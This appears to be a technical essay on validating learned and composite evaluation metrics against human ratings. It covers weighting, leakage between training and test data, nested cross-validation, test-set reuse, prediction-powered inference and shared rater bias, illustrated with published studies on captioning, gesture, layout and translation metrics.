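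Let $c$ be the correlation between the equal-weight score and the ideal one. Equal weights lose $\rho^2(1-c^2)$ of squared correlation, and fitted weights lose roughly $(1-\rho^2)(p-1)/n$ on new data. If 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 really were the best weights for the index and gave a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings, the two losses would be equal at about 50 ratings. With seven components and the same $\rho$ and $c$, the company would need nearly 150 ratings before fitted weights did better than equal ones. When companies validate an index on 60 answers, either kind of weighting could do better, and they could find out which by reporting the held-out correlation of an equal-weight version beside their own. In IWR-Bench, the search for $w$ ended at 0.5, which is equal weighting.

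Dawes's own examples show that equal weights are not always best. In one, researchers used 11 personality-test scales to distinguish neurotic from psychotic patients, with 861 patients for fitting the weights. On new data, regression weights reached 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. With that many cases the fitted weights were stable, and the scales evidently differed in usefulness. Equal weights also give redundant measures too much influence. A developer who includes three versions of a readability formula unintentionally triples the weight on readability.

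Equal weights are riskier when components are negatively correlated, as brevity and completeness are in a chatbot's answers. If two components correlate at 0.5, a score with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 correlates at 0.97 with the equal-weight version. If they correlate at −0.5, the two scores correlate at only 0.82, and the choice of weights starts to determine which answers score highest.

Equal weighting is also no protection once ratings have picked the components. Cureton's test was a simple count of tags, each worth one point.

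## Which data must be held back

Corrections such as adjusted $R^2$ require a count of every choice the ratings influenced, which developers rarely keep. Testing on held-out ratings makes the count unnecessary, but those ratings may still share answers or raters with the data used for fitting. For example, a new rater may score an answthat the weights were already fitted to, or a rater whose earlier scores were used in fitting may score a chatbot that nobody has rated before.

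### Five kinds of split

Developers can hold back several things, and each supports a different claim.

| Held back from the fitting | What good agreement supports |
|---|---|
| Items, such as answers and their prompts | The score works on new outputs from the same systems |
| Raters | The score matches people other than those who set its weights |
| Systems | The score can judge a model that was not in the fitting set |
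| A later period | The score still works after models, users and topics have changed |
| A domain | The score works on a subject or language it was not fitted to |

Passing one of these tests doesn't imply passing another. For example, the PARADISE function fitted to novice users of a telephone system failed on experienced users of the same system. The right split depends on what the developer will use the score for. A company that wants to know whether its next chatbot beats the current one should hold back whole systems, preferably the newest. Holding back a random fifth of the current chatbot's answers only tests whether the score works on other answers from that chatbot, which is easier.

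Testing whether an index works for new raters judging new answers leaves many ratings unused. Suppose 15 people each rate all 60 answers. The company could fit the index's weights to ten raters' scores for 40 answers and test them on the other five raters' scores for the other 20. That uses 44 percent of the ratings for fitting and 11 percent for testing. The company can't use the remaining 44 percent for this test because each of those ratings shares either a rater or an answer with the fitting set.

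### How a random split leaks

Suppose five people rate each of the 60 answers, which gives 300 ratings. An analyst shuffles the ratings, fits a score to 240 of them and tests it on the remaining 60 ratings. For any test rating, each of the other four ratings of the same answer has about an 80 percent chance of being in the fitting set, and the chance that none of the four is in it is less than 1 in 600. Nearly every test rating therefore belongs to an answer that the score was fitted to.

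A flexible model can exploit this by memorising the average rating of each answer. If ratings have reliability $a$, the average of $k$ ratings of an answer correlates with one more rating of the same answer at

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a + (1-a)/k}}.$$

With a reliability of 0.5 and three ratings per answer in the fitting set, a lookup table that stores each answer's average rating and ignores its text would get a correlation of 0.61 with held-out ratings of the same answers, although it would be useless on new answers. An index with three weights can't store 60 averages, so it gains much less from this leak.

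Developers should put all the ratings of an answer on the same side of the split between training and test data, and should usually keep all the answers to a prompt together too. They need to check for overlap by comparing the content itself, because file names and identifiers are unreliable. In Spica, a collection of rated image captions, the training and test sets share no image identifiers, but 39.2 percent of the test images are also in the training set under a different identifier.

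### Making every choice inside the fold

Cross-fitting avoids setting aside a large test set, but it works only if developers repeat, for each fold, every choice that used the ratings. In the earlier case of 30 useless candidate components and 37 ratings, suppose a developer picks the five candidates that correlate best with all 37 ratings, then divides the data into five folds and refits only the weights in each one. By a rough calculation, the cross-validated correlation would still be around 0.4, because the test ratings had already helped choose the components, as in Kriegeskorte and colleagues' random-number experiment.

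Nested cross-validation prevents this by putting one cross-validation inside another:

1. Divide the answers into five parts and set the first part aside.
2. Use only the other four parts to exclude careless raters, choose components, standardise them and fit the weights. If a setting needs tuning, such as the number of components, do it with a second cross-validation within these four parts.
3. Freeze the resulting score and apply it to the first part.
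4. Start again from nothing for each of the other four parts.
5. Compare all the out-of-fold scores with the ratings.

The five rounds may select different components, and a choice that changes from round to round probably reflects chance. The result describes the whole procedure rather than any one set of weights. Developers usually refit on all the data afterwards to get their final weights, which is reasonable because more data should improve them slightly.

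Some choices can't be remade for each fold in five-fold cross-validation. A developer who has spent a week rewriting a judge's prompt while looking at all the ratings can't forget the held-out ratings and start again for each fold. Only ratings the developer has never looked at can give an unbiased test of that judge's scores.

### New raters judging the same pairs

A study of web page layouts shows how much the choice of fold matters. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation*, Virdi and Pu (2026) asked people to describe a target layout to a language model, which tried to rebuild it over several turns. To score how close each attempt came, the researchers showed 19 raters pairs of attempts at the same target, asked which was closer, and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry model to the 718 choices left after removing ties and attention checks.

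The score started with 14 geometric components. Virdi and Pu dropped those that never varied and one near-duplicate, leaving ten. They then removed the component with the smaller fitted weight from each strongly correlated pair, which left five. Recall, the share of the target's labelled elements that the attempt contained, was by far the most important. The five-component version predicted 87.9 percent of choices across five folds, compared with 87.3 percent for the ten-component version. Virdi and Pu also held out one rater at a time, refitted the weights to the other 18 and predicted the missing rater's choices. Accuracy averaged 88.3 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for a baseline based on the order of the turns. They then fitted the final weights to all 718 choices.

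The held-out raters' choices had already helped pick the five components, so these tests were not fully nested. This probably made little difference, since the ten-component version did almost as well. A bigger limitation is that all 19 raters judged the same 50 pairs, built from 25 attempts at five targets. Any two raters agreed on about 89 percent of the pairs, so a lookup table of the other 18 raters' majority choices would have predicted the held-out rater at least about as well as the fitted score, without measuring anything about the layouts. Five weights can't memorise 50 pairs, so the score presumably captured something about layouts. Virdi and Pu could have held out one target at a time to show that the score works on new layouts.

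Virdi and Pu then used the score to compare people with AI models at giving instructions, and the AI models scored higher. This comparison requires the score to work for new systems, but the raters had judged only attempts directed by people. Virdi and Pu found that 83.8 percent of the 420 AI-directed attempts fell within the range of component values in the rated attempts. The main exception was the component for how well the elements' proportions matched, where 12.1 percent of AI-directed attempts exceeded the highest value among the rated attempts. That component also accounts for most of the gap between people and AI models, so they call the result exploratory.

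### New clips from the same four systems

Composite scores for animated speakers raise a similar problem. In *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four systems generate body movements for 15 clips of speech, producing 60 animations. They used ratings from 101 people on five qualities, with one group watching muted videos and another watching with sound. For each quality, they fitted a weighted sum of 13 automatic measures to the average ratings.

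With 13 free weights and 60 animations, a composite of useless measures would have a correlation of about 0.47 with the ratings it was fitted to, so a held-out test was essential. Milkin and colleagues left out one animation at a time and computed both the standardisation and the weights from the other 59. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the predictions for the left-out animations and their ratings.

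| Quality | Composite score | Gain over the best single measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 0.657 | 0.047 |
| Motion diversity | 0.538 | 0.012 |
| Absence of animation errors | 0.707 | 0.082 |
| Speech timing | 0.744 | 0.025 |
| Match with the content of the speech | 0.782 | 0.081 |

The comparison with single measures is slightly unfair to the composite scores. Milkin and colleagues picked the best single measure for each quality using all 60 animations, which biases its correlation upward. The composite scores' correlations are out-of-fold, so they don't have this selection bias.

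The folds are the weak point, and Milkin and colleagues partly acknowledge this by saying the 60 animations are not fully independent. When they left out one system's animation for a clip, the fitting set still contained that system's other 14 animations and the other three systems' animations for the same clip. Raters gave one of the systems, GestureLSM, the lowest average for all five qualities. It also averaged 1.54 on a measure of smoothness, while the other three averaged between −0.60 and 0.05. A fitted score could therefore match the ratings partly by using measures like smoothness to identify the system and assign its usual rating. This would not make the score accurate for a fifth system. Holding out whole systems would test whether the score works on new ones, though with only four the result would be very uncertain.

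### Test ratings inside another collection's training set

Even when a developer splits one collection of ratings correctly, its training set can still overlap with another collection's test set. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigates this problem for learned captioning metrics, which are models trained on human ratings to score how well a caption describes an image. Three collections of ratings supply most of the training data. The metric Polos is trained on Polaris, DENEB on Nebula, and Pearl on Spica. Their creators built the three collections one after another from overlapping material, and each collection has its own training and test sets.

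Zhang and colleagues matched images by their pixels and captions by their exact text. They counted a test sample as duplicated if the same image and caption appeared with a human score in a training set.

| Training set | Polaris test set | Nebula test set | Spica test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 0 | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula | 50.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Spica | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The 68.4 percent is a share of individual ratings. Only 32 percent of the distinct image-caption pairs in the Polaris test set also appear in Spica, but these are the pairs that several people rated. The average rating was identical in both datasets for 96.7 percent of these pairs, so a model trained on Spica has largely been trained on the Polaris test answers. A looser search that included re-saved images and slightly altered captions raised the large percentages by less than one point.

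Each metric's own paper tests it on sets that its training data hardly overlaps, so Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the published results for these metrics are wrong. Overlap becomes a problem when researchers compare metrics across collections. For example, the papers on DENEB and Pearl both use Polos as a baseline on the Nebula test set, but Polos was trained on almost a quarter of that set.

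To find out how much the duplicates matter, Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl three times on the published Spica training set and three times on a version without any duplicated test samples. Pearl's agreement with the Polaris test ratings fell from 61.32 to 57.61 (Kendall correlation × 100). That drop alone doesn't prove memorisation, because the second training set was 13.7 percent smaller and Pearl might have learned less from it.

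They separated the two explanations with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the effect of the change on two groups. A general loss of quality should lower Pearl's agreement on all test samples, but a loss of memorised answers should lower it only on duplicated ones. If $\Delta$ is the gain from training on the published set instead of the deduplicated one, the gain specific to duplicates is

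$$I = \Delta_{\text{duplicated}} - \Delta_{\text{unseen images}} = 6.45 - 1.20 = 5.24,$$

allowing for rounding. The 95 percent interval runs from 4.08 to 6.42.

This calculation assumes that losing ordinary training data would affect both groups equally. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the same number of similar samples while leaving the duplicates in. Pearl kept its full advantage on the duplicated samples and gained almost nothing on unseen images, so its specific gain was 7.19 points. The amount of training data therefore can't explain the result.

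The gain also grew during training. After one pass through the training data (an epoch), versions trained with the duplicates led by 2.5 points on the duplicated samples. The lead reached 10.4 points by the fifth epoch, while the two groups' agreement on all other samples stayed within half a point of each other. The 10.4-point lead is based on only one run on each side, since most runs had stopped by then. After three epochs, eight runs with duplicates led three runs without them by about 7.3 points.

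DENEB's specific gain was only 0.33 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.76, although its training set contained half of the Polaris test samples with the same ratings. One reason is that Nebula stores a single average rating per pair, whereas Spica stores every rating separately, so a duplicated pair appeared 6.4 times per epoch on average in Pearl's training.

The type of model matters too, and Zhang and colleagues measured this with cross-fitting. They divided the images in a training set into five parts and trained five versions of a model, each leaving out a different part. For any duplicated sample, four versions had trained on it and one hadn't. They compared each of the four with the fifth separately, because averaging the four would itself have improved agreement. For the Polaris test samples in Spica, training on a sample raised agreement by 2.1 points for a ridge regression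 (a linear regression that keeps its weights small) and 8.4 points for a three-layer neural network. The same network gained only 3.2 points from Nebula's copies, which supports the explanation based on repetition. On images outside the training set, where there should be no effect, all the differences were within 0.4 points of zero.

Developers therefore can't work out how inflated a correlation is from the number of duplicates, because the same overlap raises some models' correlations much more than others'. The inflation can still change a ranking. If Zhang and colleagues had ranked the version of Pearl trained on the published data, it would have come first on the Polaris test set in 99.8 percent of their resampled comparisons. The version retrained without duplicates came 12th. The ridge regression came 4th, ahead of Polos, DENEB and Pearl.

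Under one protocol for future comparisons of caption metrics, researchers rank a metric only if its training set contains no samples from the test set. If the published version was trained on test samples, they have to retrain it without the shared samples or leave it unranked. They should average results over at least three training runs, state how they chose the final checkpoint, and compare metrics on the same resampled images, correcting for the number of comparisons. They should also report separate figures for spotting the worst captions and ranking the rest, and include a human reference.

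Some test images appeared in the training set with different captions. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that this overlap helped Pearl, but only 958 such samples were left after they removed the lowest-rated captions, which are almost uninformative here. An effect of a few points is still possible, so until this is settled, the cautious choice is to split by image instead of by image and caption.

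### How a test set wears out

Even a separate test set loses value when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose a reward model benchmark has 1,000 held-out pairs, and a developer submits 100 scorers that choose between the answers at random. The best one will get about 54 percent right by luck. The developer can score higher by reversing the choices of every scorer that got less than half right and taking a majority vote of all 100. The vote would get about 60 percent right on the benchmark but 50 percent on new pairs. This works because each reported accuracy gives the developer a little information about the held-out ratings, even if the developer never sees them.

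Honest developers can cause a milder version of this by keeping changes that raise the benchmark result and dropping those that don't. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed an algorithm called the Ladder to limit this effect on competition leaderboards. It announces a new result only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and rounds that result to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Competitors therefore get no feedback from small lucky improvements, and the possible error in the best reported result grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

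Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a more general method, the reusable holdout, in the same year. An analyst sends a question, such as how accurate a scorer is, to a program that holds both the fitting data and the held-out data. If the two data sets give nearly the same answer, the program returns the fitting-data answer, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If the answers differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the analyst needs fresh data. The program also adds noise to the threshold so that an analyst can't work out the held-out values by probing it.

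These methods need large test sets. With 60 held-out answers, a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.1. The Ladder's margin would have to be at least that big to be safe, and it would hide most real improvements. A company with only 60 held-out answers does better to fix every choice in advance and use those answers once.

It is less clear how often reusing test data causes serious harm in practice. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though competitors had received repeated feedback from a public test set. But many of those test sets were far larger than a typical set of human ratings, so the finding is only weak reassurance for someone tuning a composite score.

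### Submitting scores before the ratings exist

Developers can't tune a score to ratings that nobody has collected yet. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) uses this idea in its yearly competition for automatic measures of translation quality. The organisers release translations, participants send in scores for them, and the organisers then compare the scores with human ratings.

The latest edition, WMT26 (2026), left little time for tuning because the organisers released the test set on 23 July and closed submissions on 2 August. The ratings had evidently not been collected yet, since the organisers had selected documents by estimating which ones people would rate. They removed English to Korean at release because they couldn't obtain ratings for it. Participants could predict the location and severity of errors, a quality score for each passage, or whether a passage was free of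 errors.

In this design, each edition has new source texts and translations, often from newer systems. About half of the 21 language pairs in WMT26 were also new. Participants may still train on ratings from earlier years, so the competition tests whether what they learned carries over to the new data. The design doesn't remove bias that the earlier and new raters share.

Results can also change between editions. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, but that older measures using a reference translation beat them on individual segments. For 2026, *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, cites the official findings for eight priority language pairs. The best entry reached 0.924 on soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the statistical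 confidence that one system beats another when calculated from an evaluator's scores and when calculated from human ratings. Evaluators based on language models clearly beat conventional measures such as chrF, which counts overlapping strings of characters.

*Hy-MT3* also reports 0.920 for its own evaluator, TransRubric, and calls it on par with the best entry. However, the comparison uses results that the organisers had already published, so TransRubric's scores didn't have to be fixed before the ratings existed. Nothing suggests that the developers tuned TransRubric to those ratings, but the 0.920 can't rule this out, whereas a blind submission would have.

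### Using the same ratings to fit and correct a score

Holding back ratings is frustrating when there are only 60. Developers who want to estimate an average, such as the overall quality of a chatbot's answers, can use every rating both to fit the score and to correct it.

The basic method is prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human ratings with automatic scores for many more outputs. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between translation systems. For a single chatbot, let $S$ be the automatic score and $Y$ the human rating on the same scale, with $L$ rated answers and $U$ unrated ones. The estimate of the average rating is

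$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} S_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} (Y_j - S_j).$$

If the company's index averages 0.75 on 10,000 unrated answers but is 0.08 too high on average for the 60 rated ones, the estimate is 0.75 − 0.08 = 0.67. Even a large bias in the index doesn't bias the estimate, because the average error is subtracted. A good index makes the estimate more precise, since its errors vary less than the ratings do.

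Gao and colleagues multiply $S$ by a tuning factor in both sums, so that a score weakly correlated with the ratings has little influence. With the best factor and many unrated outputs, the share of ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between scores and ratings. A score with a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25 percent, so 60 ratings give about the same precision as 80 would without the score. For comparisons between two systems, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores and the differences in their ratings. Even a negative correlation saves ratings, because the tuning factor can be negative.

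All this assumes that the 60 ratings weren't used to train the index. If the company had fitted the index to those ratings by ordinary regression with an intercept, the errors on those answers would average exactly zero, so the correction would be zero however wrong the index was on new answers. A flexible model could match all 60 ratings exactly, which would make the estimate look far more precise than it was.

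Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès solved this in 2024 with cross-prediction-powered inference, which uses cross-fitting. The company divides its 60 rated answers into five folds of 12 and fits five versions of the index, leaving out one fold each time. It scores every unrated answer with all five versions and averages the results. It scores each rated answer only with the version that wasn't fitted to it. If $S^{(k)}$ is the version fitted without fold $k$, the estimate is

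$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{5U}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_{\text{unrated}} S^{(k)}_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_{j \in \text{fold } k} \big(Y_j - S^{(k)}_j\big).$$

Suppose the five versions average 0.74, 0.76, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.77 on the unrated answers, or 0.75 overall, and the out-of-fold scores are 0.06 too high on average. The estimate is then 0.75 − 0.06 = 0.69. Each version's error on the fold it wasn't fitted on is a fair sample of its error on the unrated answers, so the errors cancel out on average, as they did for an index fitted elsewhere. Every rating helps to fit four versions and correct the fifth. If the company also uses the ratings to select components, it has to repeat the selection for each version, leaving out that version's held-out fold.

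The corrected average is an estimate of the average rating these raters would have given, including any bias they share. The correction requires the rated answers to be a random sample from the same source as the unrated ones. If a company trains its chatbot to raise the index, the new answers come from a different source, so the company can't use the old ratings to correct the index's average on them. It has to pay people to rate a sample of the new answers.

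## What agreement with new ratings can and cannot show

Suppose the company froze its chatbot index, collected ratings of new answers from new raters, and found almost the same correlation as before. The new raters may still share the old raters' biases, and a small model shows how much this matters.

### Quality, shared bias and noise

Write each rating as the sum of three parts:

$$Y = Q + B + E.$$

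$Q$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the bias raters share, and $E$ is noise, meaning error that varies between raters. For the chatbot, $B$ might be the extra credit all raters give to answers that sound confident. Suppose the three parts are uncorrelated across answers and have variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the ratings have a variance of 2.

Now compare two scores. The first, $S_1 = Q + B$, copies the raters' bias along with quality. The second, $S_2 = Q + U$, contains an error $U$ that also has a variance of 0.5 but is unrelated to anything the raters do, such as a readability formula that misreads bullet points. Both scores have a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 1 with true quality, so both correlate with it at $1/\sqrt{1.5} = 0.82$. Their correlations with a new rating are very different:

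$$\operatorname{corr}(S_1, Y) = \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{1.5 \times 2}} = 0.87, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(S_2, Y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.5 \times 2}} = 0.58.$$

Held-out ratings therefore favour the score that learned the raters' bias, although the two scores are equally good. Even a perfect measure of quality would lose to $S_1$:

| Score | With one new rating | With the average of five new ratings | With true quality |
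|---|---|---|---|
| Quality plus the raters' bias | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Quality plus unrelated error | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Quality alone | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Paying for five raters per answer instead of one raises all three correlations because averaging reduces noise. But the ranking stays wrong, so the extra ratings don't help the company choose.

The company can't work out the size of $B$ from these ratings either. They show only that 1.5 units of variance recur from rater to rater and 0.5 units don't. The ratings would look the same if all 1.5 units were quality, in which case $S_1$ would be a perfect score.

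What the company can do is put limits on the damage. Call $Q + B$ the raters' consensus, which is what the average of a very large number of their ratings would approach. If a score correlates with the consensus at $r$, and the consensus correlates with quality at $q$, the score's correlation with quality must lie within

$$rq \pm \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-q^2)}.$$

In the example $q$ is 0.82, so a score that correlates with the consensus at 0.9 could correlate with quality at anything from 0.48 to 0.99. If the company had reason to believe that $q$ was 0.95, the range would narrow to 0.72–0.99. High agreement with new ratings is therefore good evidence about quality when there are separate reasons to trust the raters, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

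Raters from a different pool can help. Suppose the company hires experts who check every fact and so don't share the bias towards confident answers, but whose ratings are just as noisy. $S_1$ and $S_2$ would both correlate with the experts' ratings at 0.67, and the perfect measure would correlate best, at 0.82. The drop from 0.87 to 0.67 would show that $S_1$ had learned something specific to the first pool. This works only to the extent that the experts' biases differ from the first pool's.

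### Reliability and the number of raters

In this model the ratings have a reliability of 1.5/2 = 0.75, which is also the correlation between two raters' scores for the same answers. The bias counts towards reliability because raters share it.

Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula in 1910 for the reliability of an average. If single ratings have reliability $a$, the average of $k$ of them has reliability

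$$a_k = \frac{ka}{1 + (k-1)a}.$$

With $a = 0.75$, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 3.75/4, or 0.94. The company would need seven raters per answer to reach 0.95, or 29 if single ratings had a reliability of 0.4. But in the model, the average of five ratings correlates with true quality at 0.79, and adding more raters from this pool could not raise that correlation above 0.82.

Measured reliability depends on who repeats the rating. A rater may have stable quirks, such as a dislike of bullet points. If the company asks her to rate the same answers again a month later, the quirks recur and count as reliable, whereas a different rater wouldn't share them. If quirks make up 0.2 of the 0.5 units of noise, the same person's two ratings would correlate at 0.85, while two people's ratings would correlate at 0.75. Putting 0.85 into the Spearman-Brown formula would overstate the reliability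 of an average over several people.

### Correcting for noisy ratings

Noise in the ratings lowers a score's correlation with them even if the score is excellent. Spearman had proposed a correction for this in 1904, known as the correction for attenuation. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{SY}}{\sqrt{a}}.$$

Correcting for the ratings' unreliability gives the right answer if raters share no bias. Without $B$ in the model, the ratings have a variance of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.67. $S_2$ correlates with them at 0.67, and dividing by $\sqrt{0.67}$ gives 0.82, its true correlation with quality.

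With the bias back in, the correction gives 0.87/0.87 = 1.00 for $S_1$ and 0.58/0.87 = 0.67 for $S_2$, although both scores correlate with quality at 0.82. A company that reported the corrected figure for $S_1$ would be claiming a perfect index. The formula removes noise but leaves in everything else that recurs in the ratings, so it estimates correlation with the consensus, not with quality.

The correction also assumes that the score and the ratings share no noise, which is false if the developer computes the correlation on ratings it used to fit the score. A flexible model that had memorised every rating would have a correlation of 1, and the corrected value would be 1/0.87 = 1.15, which is impossible for a correlation. Corrected values above 1 can also come from underestimating reliability, which often happens with few raters. Either way, the developer should report the uncorrected correlation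 and the reliability beside the corrected figure.

Some scores are noisy too. A language model used as a judge may give the same output different scores on different runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measures this inconsistency across several text-generation tasks. Also dividing the correlation by the square root of the scores' reliability estimates how the judge would do if its scores were averaged over many runs. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.75, the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the observed correlation is 0.5, correcting for the ratings alone gives 0.58 and correcting for both gives 0.65. The 0.65 is appropriate only if the developer plans to average many runs.

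### People who agree with people, and judges who agree with judges

Published agreement figures sometimes contain traces of shared bias. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) is about chatbot replies that comfort users without helping them, a failure called goal displacement. For example, a user who has lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A displaced reply says to take time to process the news and lean on friends, but doesn't mention filing for unemployment benefits.

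The benchmark has 230 such scenarios, which Ariel and Laban wrote themselves, and 4,134 replies from 18 models. They scored every reply from 0 to 3 on how far it advanced the user's goal (goal fidelity) and how far comforting language replaced help (displacement). They scored displacement with a deletion test, in which the rater imagines removing all purely supportive sentences and judges whether a complete reply remains. They also scored whether replies recognised hard constraints, such as a missed deadline.

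Two outside raters recruited online scored 191 of the replies using the same rubric, and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, scored all of them. The table gives agreement as weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Comparison | Replies | Goal fidelity | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author with the other | 4,134 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
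| One outside rater with the other | 191 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Outside raters' average with the authors | 191 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 with Kimi-K2 | 4,134 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Authors' average with GPT-4.1 | 4,134 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Authors' average with Kimi-K2 | 4,134 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Ariel and Laban concede that two people who wrote a rubric together will agree on it "almost by construction", so they rely on outside raters. On 96 replies to scenarios designed to provoke displacement, the outside raters found it in 8.3 percent of replies from frontier models, compared with 4.2 percent in Ariel and Laban's own scores, and in 33.3 percent of replies from small open models, compared with 42.9 percent. The ordering of models was still much the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 across the nine models that had at least five of these replies. This is good evidence that outsiders can apply the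 rubric. But because they used the same rubric, their agreement can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, such as a rule that counts useful encouragement as padding.

The goal fidelity figures suggest that people and AI judges are measuring somewhat different things. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the authors' average has a reliability of about 0.95, and the agreement between the judges puts theirs at about 0.80. If both groups were measuring the same quality and differed only through noise, they should agree at about $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.80} = 0.87$, but they agree at about 0.70. (This treats weighted kappa as a correlation, which is roughly right when raters use the scale in similar ways.) The members of at least one group must therefore share some influence on their ratings that the other group lacks. Agreement data can't show which group is closer to the truth.

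### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Researchers often report a score's result beside a human reference level, which measures how well people agree with each other on the same outputs. A score can exceed this level, although readers naturally take it as the maximum. In the model, two raters' scores correlate at 0.75, but $S_1$ correlates with one rater's scores at 0.87, because a second rater adds noise and $S_1$ doesn't. The maximum correlation with a single rating is the square root of the reliability, which is 0.87 here.

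The perfect measure of quality reaches only 0.71, below the human level, because it lacks the raters' bias. A score that reproduces this bias can exceed the human level.

The level of agreement also depends on how researchers compute it. If two people rate each answer and a developer compares one rater's scores with the average of both, that rater's noise affects both sets of scores. In the model, her correlation with the average is 0.94, higher than the 0.93 that the noiseless consensus would get. Leave-one-rater-out labels avoid this overlap because they use only the other raters' scores. Her correlation then falls to 0.75. Ariel and Laban define leave-one-out labels alongside their main ones, which average both authors' scores. With two raters per reply, each leave-one-out label is one person's score, so it is noisier than the average.

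The image captioning audit gives a real case of scores passing the human level. Zhang and colleagues, who found test ratings inside other collections' training sets, also tested vision-language models that had no training on human caption ratings. Each of these zero-shot judges received an image, a caption to rate and reference captions that people had written, and gave a rating from 0 to 9. For the human level, the researchers took each individual rating and compared it with the other ratings of the same caption. (Their text describes the comparison as one with a single held-out rating, but their formula averages all the others.)

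They left out captions with the lowest possible rating and measured agreement as Kendall correlations × 100. Three judges significantly exceeded the human level on two test sets:

| | Polaris | Spica |
|---|---|---|
| Human level | 31.1 | 30.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 32.8 | 33.1 |

Most of the other metrics were significantly below the human level, 22 of 31 on Polaris and 19 of 30 on Spica. No metric was significantly above the human level on Flickr8k-Expert, an older test set where people agree with one another much more closely.

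An average of several people's ratings is still noisy if single ratings are unreliable enough. With a reliability of 0.25, for example, the average of five other ratings correlates with a sixth at 0.40, while the noiseless consensus correlates with it at 0.50. A judge could therefore correlate with the sixth rating at more than 0.40 and still track the consensus imperfectly. The captioning result is consistent with the judges following average opinion more steadily than a handful of people do, and isn't evidence that they detect more in the images than people do.

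### Easy distinctions inside a correlation

Zhang and colleagues left out the lowest-rated captions because an ordinary Kendall correlation mixes the skill of spotting a caption that doesn't belong to its image with the different skill of telling a good description from a slightly better one. The first is necessary but easy, as when a caption about a train appears under a picture of a dog. About a quarter of the ratings in the Polaris test set are the lowest score on a five-point scale, and most of these captions don't belong to their image.

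They show that the mixture separates exactly. Let $L$ be the group of samples with the lowest human score and $A$ the group above it. Kendall's coefficient counts pairs of samples that people scored differently. Two samples in $L$ have the same human score, so they contribute nothing, and every other pair either has one sample from each group or two from $A$. Adding up the two kinds of pairs gives

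$$\tau_{\text{all}} = w_{\text{det}}\,(2\,\text{AUC} - 1) + w_{\text{rank}}\,\tau_A.$$

The first term covers detection. AUC is the chance that the metric scores a random sample from $A$ above a random one from $L$, so guessing gives 0.5 and makes the term zero. The second covers ranking, where $\tau_A$ is the Kendall correlation within $A$. If $\ell$ is the share of samples in $L$, $m$ the number of distinct human scores overall and $m_A$ the number within $A$, the weights are

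$$w_{\text{det}} = \frac{2\ell(1-\ell)}{1-1/m}, \qquad w_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1-1/m_A}{1-1/m}\,(1-\ell)^2.$$

The weights depend only on the test set. On Polaris, 23.7 percent of samples have the lowest of five scores, which gives weights of 0.45 for detection and 0.55 for ranking. The best-ranked metric, the InternVL judge, has an AUC of 0.967 and a $\tau_A$ of 0.335. Detection contributes 0.42 of its published score of 0.60, or about 70 percent, and ranking contributes 0.18. A metric that detected bad captions equally well but ordered all the others at random would still score 0.42.

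The split matters because nearly all recent metrics are good at detection. Apart from the metrics that count overlapping words, every ranked metric has an AUC of 0.96 or 0.97 on Polaris, while their $\tau_A$ values range from 0.20 to 0.33. This difference in ranking ability changes the overall correlation by only about 0.07. Even comparing a caption's text with its closest reference caption, without looking at the image, gives an AUC of 0.98 for detecting captions whose only rating was the lowest.

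Separating the terms can also reverse a comparison. On all three recent test sets, CLIP-S, which compares image and text features without reference captions, beats the word-overlap measure BLEU-1 overall, but BLEU-1 is ahead among captions rated above the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is likely because BLEU-1 can use the references' wording to pick up small differences in quality, whereas CLIP-S was designed to tell matching captions from mismatched ones. The share due to detection also varies by test set, from 61 percent for the best metric on Composite to 97 percent on Flickr8k-CF. A metric's correlations on two test sets may therefore differ because one contains more captions with the lowest score.

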